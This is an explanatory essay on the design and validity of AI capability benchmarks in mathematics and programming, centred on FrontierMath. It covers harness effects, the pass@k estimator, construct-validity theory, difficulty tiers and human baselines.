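# Design and Validity of Frontier AI Capability Benchmarks in Mathematics and Programming

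## What a capability benchmark is and how it produces a score

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a stated method for running an AI model on them and grading the results. The score is usually a percentage, which people use to infer how able the model is in the subject the problems cover, such as mathematics or programming. Developers publish many of these scores at once. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a new model, have about forty rows.

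FrontierMath and SWE-bench are well-known families of benchmarks for mathematics and programming, respectively. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original problems that would take a specialist hours or days to solve. In SWE-bench, a model receives bug reports from open-source projects and must write a code change to fix each bug. The benchmark checks each change by running tests on the modified program.

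An item is one problem or task in a benchmark. The grader is the program, person or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model during a test, which gives it prompts, tools and limits. A language model on its own only produces text, so the harness has to run the code it writes, return the output and stop the session when the budget runs out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore points out that anyone who tests an "agent" is testing a model and a harness together.

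### One item, from prompt to point

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives all the current run settings. FrontierMath has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch has made twelve problems public and normally reports scores on the rest, which are private.

For a private Tier 4 problem, the harness sends the model a long prompt that ends with the problem and the type of answer required, such as an integer. Epoch first tells the model that it may think out loud, run Python code and submit an answer once it is confident. Epoch also advises it to start with a plan, summarise its findings now and then, and check the answer before submitting. Each Python call may run for up to 30 seconds and returns only printed output. Nothing carries over between calls, so the model has to define every variable again. It can use the standard library and eight mathematical and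 scientific packages, but it has no web search.

The model has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, which covers both what it reads and what it writes. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Once the model has used 660,000 tokens, the harness forces it to submit an answer in its next message. The conversation ends at 1,000,000 tokens, even if the model has not submitted an answer.

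The model submits its answer as a short Python function named `answer()`, which takes no inputs and returns the result. If the solution were 2⁶¹ − 1, the function could just return `2**61 - 1`. This format lets a program check very large integers and symbolic expressions exactly. The function has 30 seconds to run. A correct result scores 1 point, and a wrong or missing one scores 0. Epoch asks the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation isn't graded, so the model can get full credit for a correct number reached through a faulty argument, or none for a good argument with a slip in the last step. Lucky guesses are rare because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

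The harness repeats this for every item, and the headline score is the number of points divided by the number of items. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 correct answers. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that collates results, lists a later Epoch run in which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%. Tier 4 is therefore saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test on which every item is too hard likewise cannot distinguish low ability from very low ability.

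Graders differ in how strictly they enforce answer formats. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options each, Epoch AI measured a score of 15% for the model Yi-34B-Chat over 16 runs, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. The model had often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the grader gave no points for answers in any other format.

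### What moves the score while the model stays the same

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, budget and repeated attempts. Two testers who put in different amounts of effort will publish different scores for the same model.

The harness usually makes the largest difference. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching harnesses changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompt wording matters less on simple tests. When Epoch varied the prompt and sampling settings for one model on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so that spread could be due to chance.

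A harness can greatly lower a model's score. The clearest example comes from outside mathematics and programming, in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead of cutting it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a gap in the same direction. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The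 standard harness makes models comparable by giving them all the same plain interface, while the other shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

In a smaller example from mathematics, First Proof (2026), a project that sets AI systems research problems and has experts grade the proofs, reported in October that GPT-6 Astra alone answered 7 of 10 correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, answered 9 correctly for $1,888, about 52 times as much. With only ten problems, the two additional correct answers could be luck.

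A model's score depends on its tools as well as its memory. *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a sister project for unsolved problems that gives models a command line and web search and runs each problem four times. Models tested there have different tools from those tested with the ordinary FrontierMath harness.

A less obvious choice is how many tokens the model may use. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a limit of 1 million. GPT-5 had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems under the lower limit, so finishing those problems cannot explain the whole 4-point gain. At least some of the gain must have come from chance or from the model working differently under the higher limit.

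Most current models also have an effort setting, which governs how much they reason before answering. Its effect depends on the rest of the test setup. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Oddly, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, which is higher than at low effort. With the other harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. OpenAI's launch tables give "the maximum at any effort", which is a fair measure of how well the model can do, though choosing the best of several runs also favors lucky ones. The company's safety documentation for the previous model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, shows a curve across effort levels instead. The setting is also easy to get wrong. In its 2025 experiment, Epoch meant to run GPT-5 at high effort, but a bug in its software ran it at medium.

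A score also depends on the computing infrastructure used to run the test. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six allowances of computing resources and found that scores varied by about 6 points. Outside companies that host a model can cut replies short or refuse requests at busy times, and a careless tester will count these failures as wrong answers.

A score also depends on the version of the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 after finding errors in 42% of the set. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 35.4% for that model on the old version of Tier 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the new version. The difference between these scores reflects both a better model and a corrected test.

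A score also depends on which items are counted. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, on the old version of the benchmark. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had 28 of those problems and their solutions. The other 20 were a held-out set, meaning items whose solutions, and often whose statements, the benchmark's maintainer withholds from model developers. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). Held-out sets are meant to expose contamination, which is a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's problems or answers. Contamination would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored lower on those than on the held-out set.

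### Several attempts at one item: pass@k

Models give different answers on different runs, so the number of attempts is part of the score. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. Making exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a very noisy estimate when k is small. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, supplied the estimator now in standard use. The tester makes n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c successes, and computes

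$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The lower term, also written C(n, k), is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The upper term, C(n−c, k), is the number of those picks that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes five attempts at an item and two succeed. There are ten ways to pick a pair of attempts, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For k = 4 the estimate is 1, because any four of the attempts include at least one success. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these values over its items.

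Chen and colleagues showed that calculating pass@2 directly from the observed success rate, here as 1 − (1 − 2/5)² = 0.64, gives a result that is too low on average. For example, a model that solves an item exactly half the time has a true pass@2 of 0.75. If a tester makes two attempts, a quarter of such tests will show no successes, half will show one and a quarter will show two. This formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for these outcomes, which average 0.625 when weighted by how often they occur. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75.

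This assumes that the n attempts are independent draws from the same model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to a misuse in which n is the number of test cases run on a single program, even though a program that passes eight of ten tests is still one attempt.

Average accuracy, the share of all attempts that succeed, is the same as pass@1. It can be equal for models whose scores differ widely when they get several attempts per item. If one model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, and another solves every item half the time, both have an average accuracy of 50%. With ten attempts per item, the first still solves 50% of the items, and the second solves about 99.9% of them at least once.

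Real models fall in between. In Epoch's 2025 experiment, GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The gains shrank steadily. A second run added 5.4 points, while going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch then drew ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it another 100 times on each, and it failed every time. Across all runs of all models Epoch had on file, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch guessed that even unlimited runs would leave this figure below 70%, and allowed for up to 10% of the problems being faulty. That allowance looks too small given the 2026 corrections, and some of the problems that seemed out of reach may simply have had wrong answers on file. Anthropic advises testers that when a frontier model fails an item in all of 100 attempts, the item itself is most likely at fault.

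A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt was right. A programmer with a good set of tests can run them on ten candidate fixes and keep the one that works, but a mathematician with 32 conflicting answers still has most of the work of finding the correct one. When every attempt has to succeed, as with a customer service agent, the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A model that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time.

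### Who uses the scores

Developers use benchmarks while they build. Anthropic recommends one set of hard items that the system mostly fails, to show whether a change helps, and a separate set with a pass rate near 100%, to show whether a change has broken anything. For buyers choosing between models, the useful score comes from a single attempt in a harness like their own, at a price they would pay. The highest score across all effort settings can mislead them.

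Pass@k is more useful to forecasters. Epoch reasoned in 2025 that if any model has solved a problem once, later models will probably solve it reliably. It therefore used the 57% figure to judge whether its projection of 70% by the first half of 2026 was believable.

The last group decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level in the company's own risk framework, and tightened its safeguards before release. The evidence included expert assessments and benchmarks run with the production safeguards off. Weak elicitation is a hazard in such decisions. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons to measure what a model could do with some enhancement. Someone who steals the model or has its weights may train it further. Once the model is widely used, many people will try many prompts and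 tools. And an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test. A low score from one run without enhancement is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe, though it might be all a buyer needs.

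## Deciding what to measure, and what makes the measure valid

Validity belongs to the inference that someone draws from a benchmark score. The same score can be good enough for one decision and not for another, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid in general. Psychologists reached this view while working on tests of intelligence and personality. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

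*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) considers a model that solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might infer that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second claim goes much further beyond the score, so it needs much more evidence. Even the first is less well supported than the paper suggests, because Olympiad problems stick to school mathematics and seldom need linear algebra. But anyone can check it by giving the model the textbook questions.

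Accuracy on those questions is a criterion, something testers can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that testers can measure only through its effects. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure.

### Kinds of evidence

Content evidence concerns whether a benchmark's items fairly sample the work that the claim is about. A benchmark that contains only bug reports may cover bug fixing well, but it covers software engineering badly because engineers also design systems and review each other's code.

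Criterion evidence is a correlation between test scores and an outcome people care about. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For a coding benchmark, the outcome could be the share of a model's changes that a project's maintainers accept.

Convergent evidence is agreement between independent measures of the same ability. If FrontierMath measures skill in advanced mathematics, models that do well on it should also do well when experts mark their written proofs. Discriminant evidence shows that scores do not simply follow some other ability. If mathematics scores rise and fall with models' skill at following formatting instructions, the benchmark is partly measuring that skill.

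Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put rough limits on the share of variation in test scores that reflects the ability being measured. Suppose, using their figures in a new example, that scores on a test of mathematical reasoning correlate at 0.40 with scores on a formatting test. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 16%. If formatting has nothing to do with reasoning, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the mathematics scores is irrelevant. If the mathematics scores also correlate at 0.60 with experts' marks for proofs, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%. The method is harder to use on AI models because newer models tend to be better at both reasoning and formatting, so the two abilities will correlate even if neither depends on the other.

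*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995), which restates a framework from 1989, describes two ways a score can mislead. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and misses part of the ability it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than that ability affects the score. This can make a test too hard, as when Yi-34B-Chat scored below chance on GPQA Diamond because it put its answers in the wrong format. It can also make a test too easy, as contamination does.

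Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader ability that American teachers' standards call "mathematical power". Similarly, models can run Python in FrontierMath, so programming skill is irrelevant if the claim is about unaided mathematics but part of the ability if the claim is about mathematics done with a computer.

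Training raises a related problem, which Cronbach and Meehl discussed as coaching. A test still measures intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, but it is a poor measure if only the score improves. A developer who trains a model on thousands of benchmark-style problems can similarly check whether the model also gets better at mathematics in other forms.

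Reliability is separate from validity. A score is reliable if it stays about the same when someone repeats the measurement with another run, grader or sample of items. A benchmark with errors in its answer key could reliably score a model at 60% and still misrepresent its ability. Conversely, ten excellent research problems may represent mathematics well but give a very noisy score. Messick describes this as a conflict between depth and breadth, since long tasks leave time for only a few items. Reliability still limits validity, because a very noisy score cannot correlate strongly with anything else.

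### From separate validities to one argument

By 1989, Messick treated all these kinds of evidence as parts of construct validity. Three of the six aspects in his framework resemble ideas already discussed: content, relations with outside measures, and how far results carry over to other tasks and settings. The "substantive" aspect requires evidence that test takers used the mental processes the test is meant to measure. FrontierMath's score provides no such evidence because Epoch does not grade the model's explanation. The "structural" aspect concerns how points are combined into a score. A single total lets strong algebra make up for weak geometry, which may or may not suit the claim the score is meant to support.

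The last aspect, consequences, is the most disputed. Messick counted the social effects of using a test as part of its validity, though a harmful effect makes a use invalid only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. Shepard (2016) thought Messick's table of evidence and consequences was a mistake because it split up things that belong together. Salaudeen and colleagues follow critics who don't want everything under construct validity. They argue that if Olympiad scores reliably predict linear algebra scores, people can use them to make that prediction even while experts disagree about what the Olympiad measures. This seems right for a buyer, but it's riskier when the model will face situations unlike any in which someone has checked the prediction.

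Messick's list is long and gives a tester no starting point. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed writing out the argument from score to decision and testing its weakest assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's method, separates four inferences. Scoring turns an observation into a score, and generalisation treats that score as typical of performance under test conditions. Extrapolation extends it to performance in the real world, and implications are the decisions that follow. Kane illustrated the method with a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus. An argument that looks complete can still have a step missing, and Messick objected that Kane's seven assumptions left out the scoring structure, and that a profile of separate skills might place students better than a total score.

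### What 445 benchmarks do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how much of this evidence benchmark builders supply. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out unsuitable articles, leaving 522. Then 29 experts checked these by hand and reviewed the 445 that met all the criteria.

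The reviewers treated each benchmark as a chain of steps in which its builders choose a phenomenon to measure, turn it into a task, score performance on the task with a metric and make a claim from the result. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer.

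| Link | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | 78.2% of articles define it; 47.8% of those definitions are contested; 61.2% describe a composite of several abilities |
| Task | Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks; 42.6% reuse data from existing benchmarks; 12.3% rely only on convenience sampling, and another 27.0% use it in part |
| Metric | 81.3% use exact matching at least in part; 17.1% use a language model as judge; 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
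| Claim | 53.4% offer evidence of construct validity; 35.2% compare results with similar benchmarks; 32.4% give a human baseline |

Together, the first two figures mean that only about 41% of the articles define their phenomenon in a way that is widely accepted. Convenience sampling means using whatever data is easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model handles awkward ones. The paper's results imply a total of about 39% for convenience sampling, but its recommendations give 27.0%.

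The paper also overstates how many articles compare their results with a more realistic setting. It reports 31.2%, but its appendix shows that only 23 articles made an actual comparison. Most of the articles it counted got credit because the reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic.

The percentages are approximate because even experts find these judgments hard. Reviewers coded 46 articles twice, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The articles also stop at 2024 and exclude benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so the results describe academic practice more than the tests on which developers now compete.

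Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K:

1. **Define the phenomenon.** GSM8K's authors do, and they note that the difficulty comes from both reading and logic. They should have measured the two separately.
2. **Measure only the phenomenon.** Slips in arithmetic can hide good reasoning. Bean and colleagues would let models submit an expression for the grader to evaluate, much as FrontierMath does with its `answer()` function.
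3. **Build a representative set of items.** GSM8K's writers worked from varied prompts. Reworded versions of each question would show whether a model depends on the phrasing.
4. **Acknowledge the limits of reused data.** GSM8K's authors wrote theirs from scratch.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** GSM8K needs a held-out set and a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove the benchmark from training data. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions.
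6. **Use statistics to compare models.** GSM8K's authors report several runs with standard deviations.
7. **Analyse the errors.** They did not do this, though other researchers later sorted the errors into types and used them to improve models.
8. **Justify construct validity.** They compare GSM8K with earlier mathematics sets but do not explain how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general.

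Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but that using it to measure "logical reasoning" needs a clearer justification. They do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every recommendation and ask builders to explain any they skip.

Bean and colleagues write mainly for people building a new benchmark. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach and colleagues, 2025) also starts with the concept. Its framework has four levels: a loose background concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument and the resulting measurements. For example, a team might first define mathematical ability as "finding definite answers to problems that take a specialist days" and then write items to test it. Benchmark builders often skip the precise definition, so two teams can use the same word for different abilities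 without noticing.

Salaudeen and colleagues work in the other direction, from an existing score to the claims it can support. In their example, a model's accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, is reasonable evidence of how well it answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of how well the model answers such questions in other formats, and weaker still of its general reasoning. This approach is more useful to readers of benchmark scores, who cannot redesign the test.

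There is less guidance on evaluating agents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a review that collected 730 recommendations on AI evaluation from 52 studies but left out agent testing because its methods are so new. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) begins to fill this gap by modeling how validity problems compound across three layers of an automated test.

### Objections to borrowing from psychology

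Psychologists validated their tests on people, and a model may reach the same score in a different way. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that it is an error to treat a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human trait. The missing property is measurement invariance, which means that test takers with equal ability can expect equal scores whichever group they belong to. For example, a university mathematics exam can leave out basic arithmetic because nearly everyone who takes it has mastered arithmetic, but we can't assume that a model has.

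Some experimental evidence supports this. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) concluded that tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans might not be applicable to language models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, is more hopeful, provided that tests meet the usual standards of reliability, validity and fairness.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sühr and colleagues want tests made for AI but take their method of building and validating them from measurement theory. They object to copying questions from human tests, most strongly in the case of personality and intelligence tests. The objection matters less for a benchmark that checks whether the model fixed a bug, but it applies again when someone describes the result in human terms, such as "PhD-level".

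The psychologist Denny Borsboom argues that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning in this sense. Freiesleben notes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) that researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition.

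Freiesleben proposes going back to Cronbach and Meehl, who held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. A benchmark designer would first write down how reasoning should relate to narrower tasks and to other abilities, then build a test for each task, combine the task scores and check whether the correlations across models fit the network. If they do not, the designer has to revise the tests or the network.

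The last step is difficult because when results contradict the theory, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. For example, theories of human cognition predict that reasoning ability goes with working memory, but some studies suggest that language models are strong in reasoning and weak in working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is immature. Here it seems at least as reasonable to suspect the theory, since psychologists developed it to fit people.

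Borsboom objects that correlations, however strong, are never enough to establish validity. Freiesleben concedes that they do not prove a cause, but argues that a real cause would produce them, so a benchmark without the expected correlations is suspect on either view. This is a good reason to use correlations to reject bad benchmarks, but it helps less with predicting how a model will behave in a new setting, where the cause matters.

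Salaudeen and colleagues say that there is still no explicit network for AI abilities, so nobody can yet fully validate a claim about a model's "reasoning". They advise making narrower claims in the meantime.

### From a FrontierMath score to "this model can do research mathematics"

Getting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 accepted answers on Tier 4 to the claim that the model can do research mathematics takes six inferences.

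| From | To | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepted 40 answers | The model gave 40 correct answers | A checked answer key and a tested grader |
| The answers are correct | The model worked them out | Experts' reading of its reasoning; problems it cannot have seen |
| It solved these problems | It would solve others of the same kind | A clear account of how the problems were chosen; new problems; repeated runs and a margin of error |
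| It finds final answers | It can prove results | Written proofs that specialists have marked |
| It solves problems that others set | It can do research | Whole projects, including the choice of question, that specialists judge correct and worthwhile |
| It can do research under test conditions | It is useful to mathematicians | Trials with the tools, budgets and people they really have |

The first inference, Kane's scoring step, is much stronger now that Epoch has corrected the faulty problems. The second concerns the substantive aspect of validity in Messick's framework. A model can compute a few small cases in Python, conjecture a pattern from them and get the right number without knowing why the pattern holds.

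The third inference, generalisation, covers only the kind of problem Epoch set out to collect. All of these problems have answers that a program can check, which excludes a large part of mathematics. New problems of the same type would test this inference in a way that repeated runs on the old ones cannot.

The fourth and fifth inferences are extrapolations, and the benchmark score is weak evidence for either. First Proof's expert-graded proofs provide direct evidence on the fourth, but the margin of error is wide because there are only ten problems. The fifth is the largest extrapolation, because mathematicians choose which questions to ask and decide when to abandon an approach, while a benchmark supplies questions that are guaranteed to have answers.

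If each inference in this chain has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A narrower claim, such as "GPT-6 Astra can usually find the answer to a very hard problem that someone else has posed and a program can check," needs only the first three inferences, which all hold with a probability of about 73%.

Direct evidence can also support the broad claim without the chain. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend directly measuring what a claim is about where possible. If a model proves new theorems that specialists check and find valuable, that is better evidence that it can do research mathematics than any FrontierMath score.

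### A checklist for any benchmark

- What exactly is the claim? Is it about something testers can measure directly, or about an abstract ability?
- How do the builders define that ability, and would other specialists accept the definition?
- Where did the items come from, and which parts of the work do they leave out?
- Who checked the answer key and the grader?
- What else could have raised or lowered the score, such as answer formats, contamination or the harness?
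- How many items and runs are behind the score, and how large is the margin of error?
- Do independent tests of the same ability agree with it?
- Does the score predict the outcome that matters for the decision?
- If the evidence doesn't reach the full claim, which narrower claim does it support?

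## Choosing problems and sorting them into difficulty tiers

Benchmark builders judge how hard each candidate problem is before including it, because a benchmark that is too easy or too hard can't distinguish between models. Many then sort the accepted problems into difficulty tiers. There are five main ways to judge difficulty.

| Method | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | FrontierMath's tiers | Specialists can tell how hard a problem is for others |
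| Estimated human time | SWE-bench Verified's repair times | Harder tasks take longer, and people guess the times well |
| Measured human success | Epoch AI's competition at MIT | The people tested were suitable and had enough time |
| Contest rating | LiveCodeBench Pro's tiers | Problems that defeat contestants also defeat models |
| Observed model failure | FrontierMath's Tier 4 | The problem is hard in general, rather than faulty or awkward for one model |

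Recording which problems models fail is the only method that directly measures difficulty for models, and it does so only for the models tested. The other methods measure difficulty for people, which may not predict difficulty for models well.

### How Epoch commissioned and rated FrontierMath

By 2024, leading models had nearly saturated older mathematics sets such as GSM8K. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that Epoch worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write new problems for FrontierMath. When it launched in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems and guessed that AI would not be able to solve them for several years.

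Each FrontierMath problem had to be new, so that models could not have seen the answer in training, and had to have an answer that a program could check. Problem writers also had to make the answer hard to guess. The limit in the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark was less than a 1% chance of getting it right without doing most of the mathematics. Other mathematicians then reviewed the problems for errors, ambiguity and guessability, but they missed many faults. Epoch AI estimated at launch that 7% of the problems were faulty, but its 2026 corrections affected 42%.

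FrontierMath's answers have to be checkable by a program because Epoch has hundreds of them to grade whenever it tests a model. A program can check an integer almost instantly, while a written proof takes a specialist's time. Problem writers therefore have to turn a piece of mathematics into a question with a single definite answer. For example, a question much easier than any in FrontierMath might ask how many ways dominoes can cover a board 2 squares wide and 1,000 squares long. The answer has 209 digits, so nobody will guess it, but anyone who works out the rule behind the count can compute it in a moment.

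According to the 2024 FrontierMath paper, mathematicians rated a problem's difficulty by judging how much background it required and estimating how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas and how many more to carry out the calculation.

Tier 1 problems are about as hard as difficult undergraduate or olympiad problems, though they may require more advanced tools. Tier 2 problems are at graduate level, and Tier 3 problems resemble the exploratory problems a doctoral student meets early on. Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025, is research-level mathematics. Its problem writers were mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each did a few weeks of research in their own specialty and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer.

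FrontierMath's difficulty labels are imprecise. Before Tier 4 came out, Epoch AI described Tier 3 as roughly "research level". Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now describes the upper end of Tiers 1–3 as suitable for an advanced graduate student and reserves "research-level" for Tier 4.

The mix of tiers has changed too. In November 2024, Tiers 1, 2 and 3 made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the set, but by February 2025 the shares were 20%, 40% and 40%. A model that solves 50% of Tier 1, 20% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3 would score 25% overall with the first mix and 22% with the second.

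### The human baseline at MIT

To find out how well people do on these problems, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in 2025 for about forty people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours to answer 23 FrontierMath questions. They could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

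Epoch wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, so it chose questions that needed little background or suited the participants. Seven were accessible to a strong undergraduate. The other sixteen, all from Tier 3, were in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory.

The average team solved 19% of the questions, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, which Epoch considered the best model on FrontierMath at the time, solved five questions (22%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. Together, the human teams solved eight questions (35%), including those five.

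The human team average is probably too low for a fair comparison with the model, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The combined figure is too high, because combining the teams' results gives people up to eight attempts at each question and the model only one. Epoch estimated human performance on the competition at around 20–30%.

Human performance on the whole benchmark is harder to estimate, and Epoch's published baseline of 30–50% is little more than an informed guess. Tier 3 questions made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath at the time. When Epoch reweighted the results to match the full set, the team average rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%, and the baseline comes from these two figures. But the same calculation gives o4-mini-medium about 37%, and it had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch suspects that the competition's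 Tier 1 and Tier 2 questions were easier than most in those tiers. The competition also had only three Tier 2 questions, so each one counted for about 13 percentage points after reweighting.

The teams also had little time: less than 12 minutes per question, or about an hour of one member's time on each if they split the work. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a later survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite question, and Epoch thought people might do much better with more time. The competition also took place before the 2026 corrections, so some of the 23 questions may have been faulty.

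Epoch AI predicted that models would clearly pass the 30–50% range by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a score of 38% on Tiers 1–3 for Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. The later GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

### Right answers without proofs

Many mathematicians care more about proofs than final answers, but a model can get full marks on FrontierMath by using a pattern it has not proved. In the domino example, it could count the coverings of boards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 squares long, which gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. From 3 onward, each number is the sum of the previous two, and the model could continue this pattern to a board 1,000 squares long.

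In 2025, Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 reasoning traces (the working notes a model produces before it answers) from o3-mini-high's attempts at FrontierMath problems. Thirteen of the traces led to correct answers, and in a substantial minority of those the model had skipped some of the intended reasoning, which Epoch calls "cheesing". In one case it made a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. OpenAI had run the model and sent Epoch only some of the traces, so they may not be typical.

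A further objection is that the format favours certain problems. Final-answer problems that need a new idea are hard to write, and many final-answer problems mainly test knowledge and careful calculation. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that o3-mini had solved 32% of FrontierMath using Python. Yet people with competition experience who tried the public version found that it failed on proof problems that strong school pupils could solve. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI gave the model far more time to reason in its own test than the public version had. FrontierMath's contributors also differed in how seriously they took the rule against guessing. One of them, Daniel Litt, wrote that he had not fully absorbed it.

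Epoch accepts that problems designed to prevent guessing can still allow shortcuts, but its main reply is that the mathematicians found none in most of the correct traces.

Problem writers can also choose problems in which the obvious pattern is wrong. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest number of regions you can make inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. The doubling stops there, because six points give only 31. A model that extended the pattern to twenty points would answer 524,288, but the correct answer is 5,036. Something similar seems to have happened in Tier 4. In January 2026, the person who wrote one unsolved problem told Epoch AI that models were probably failing because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

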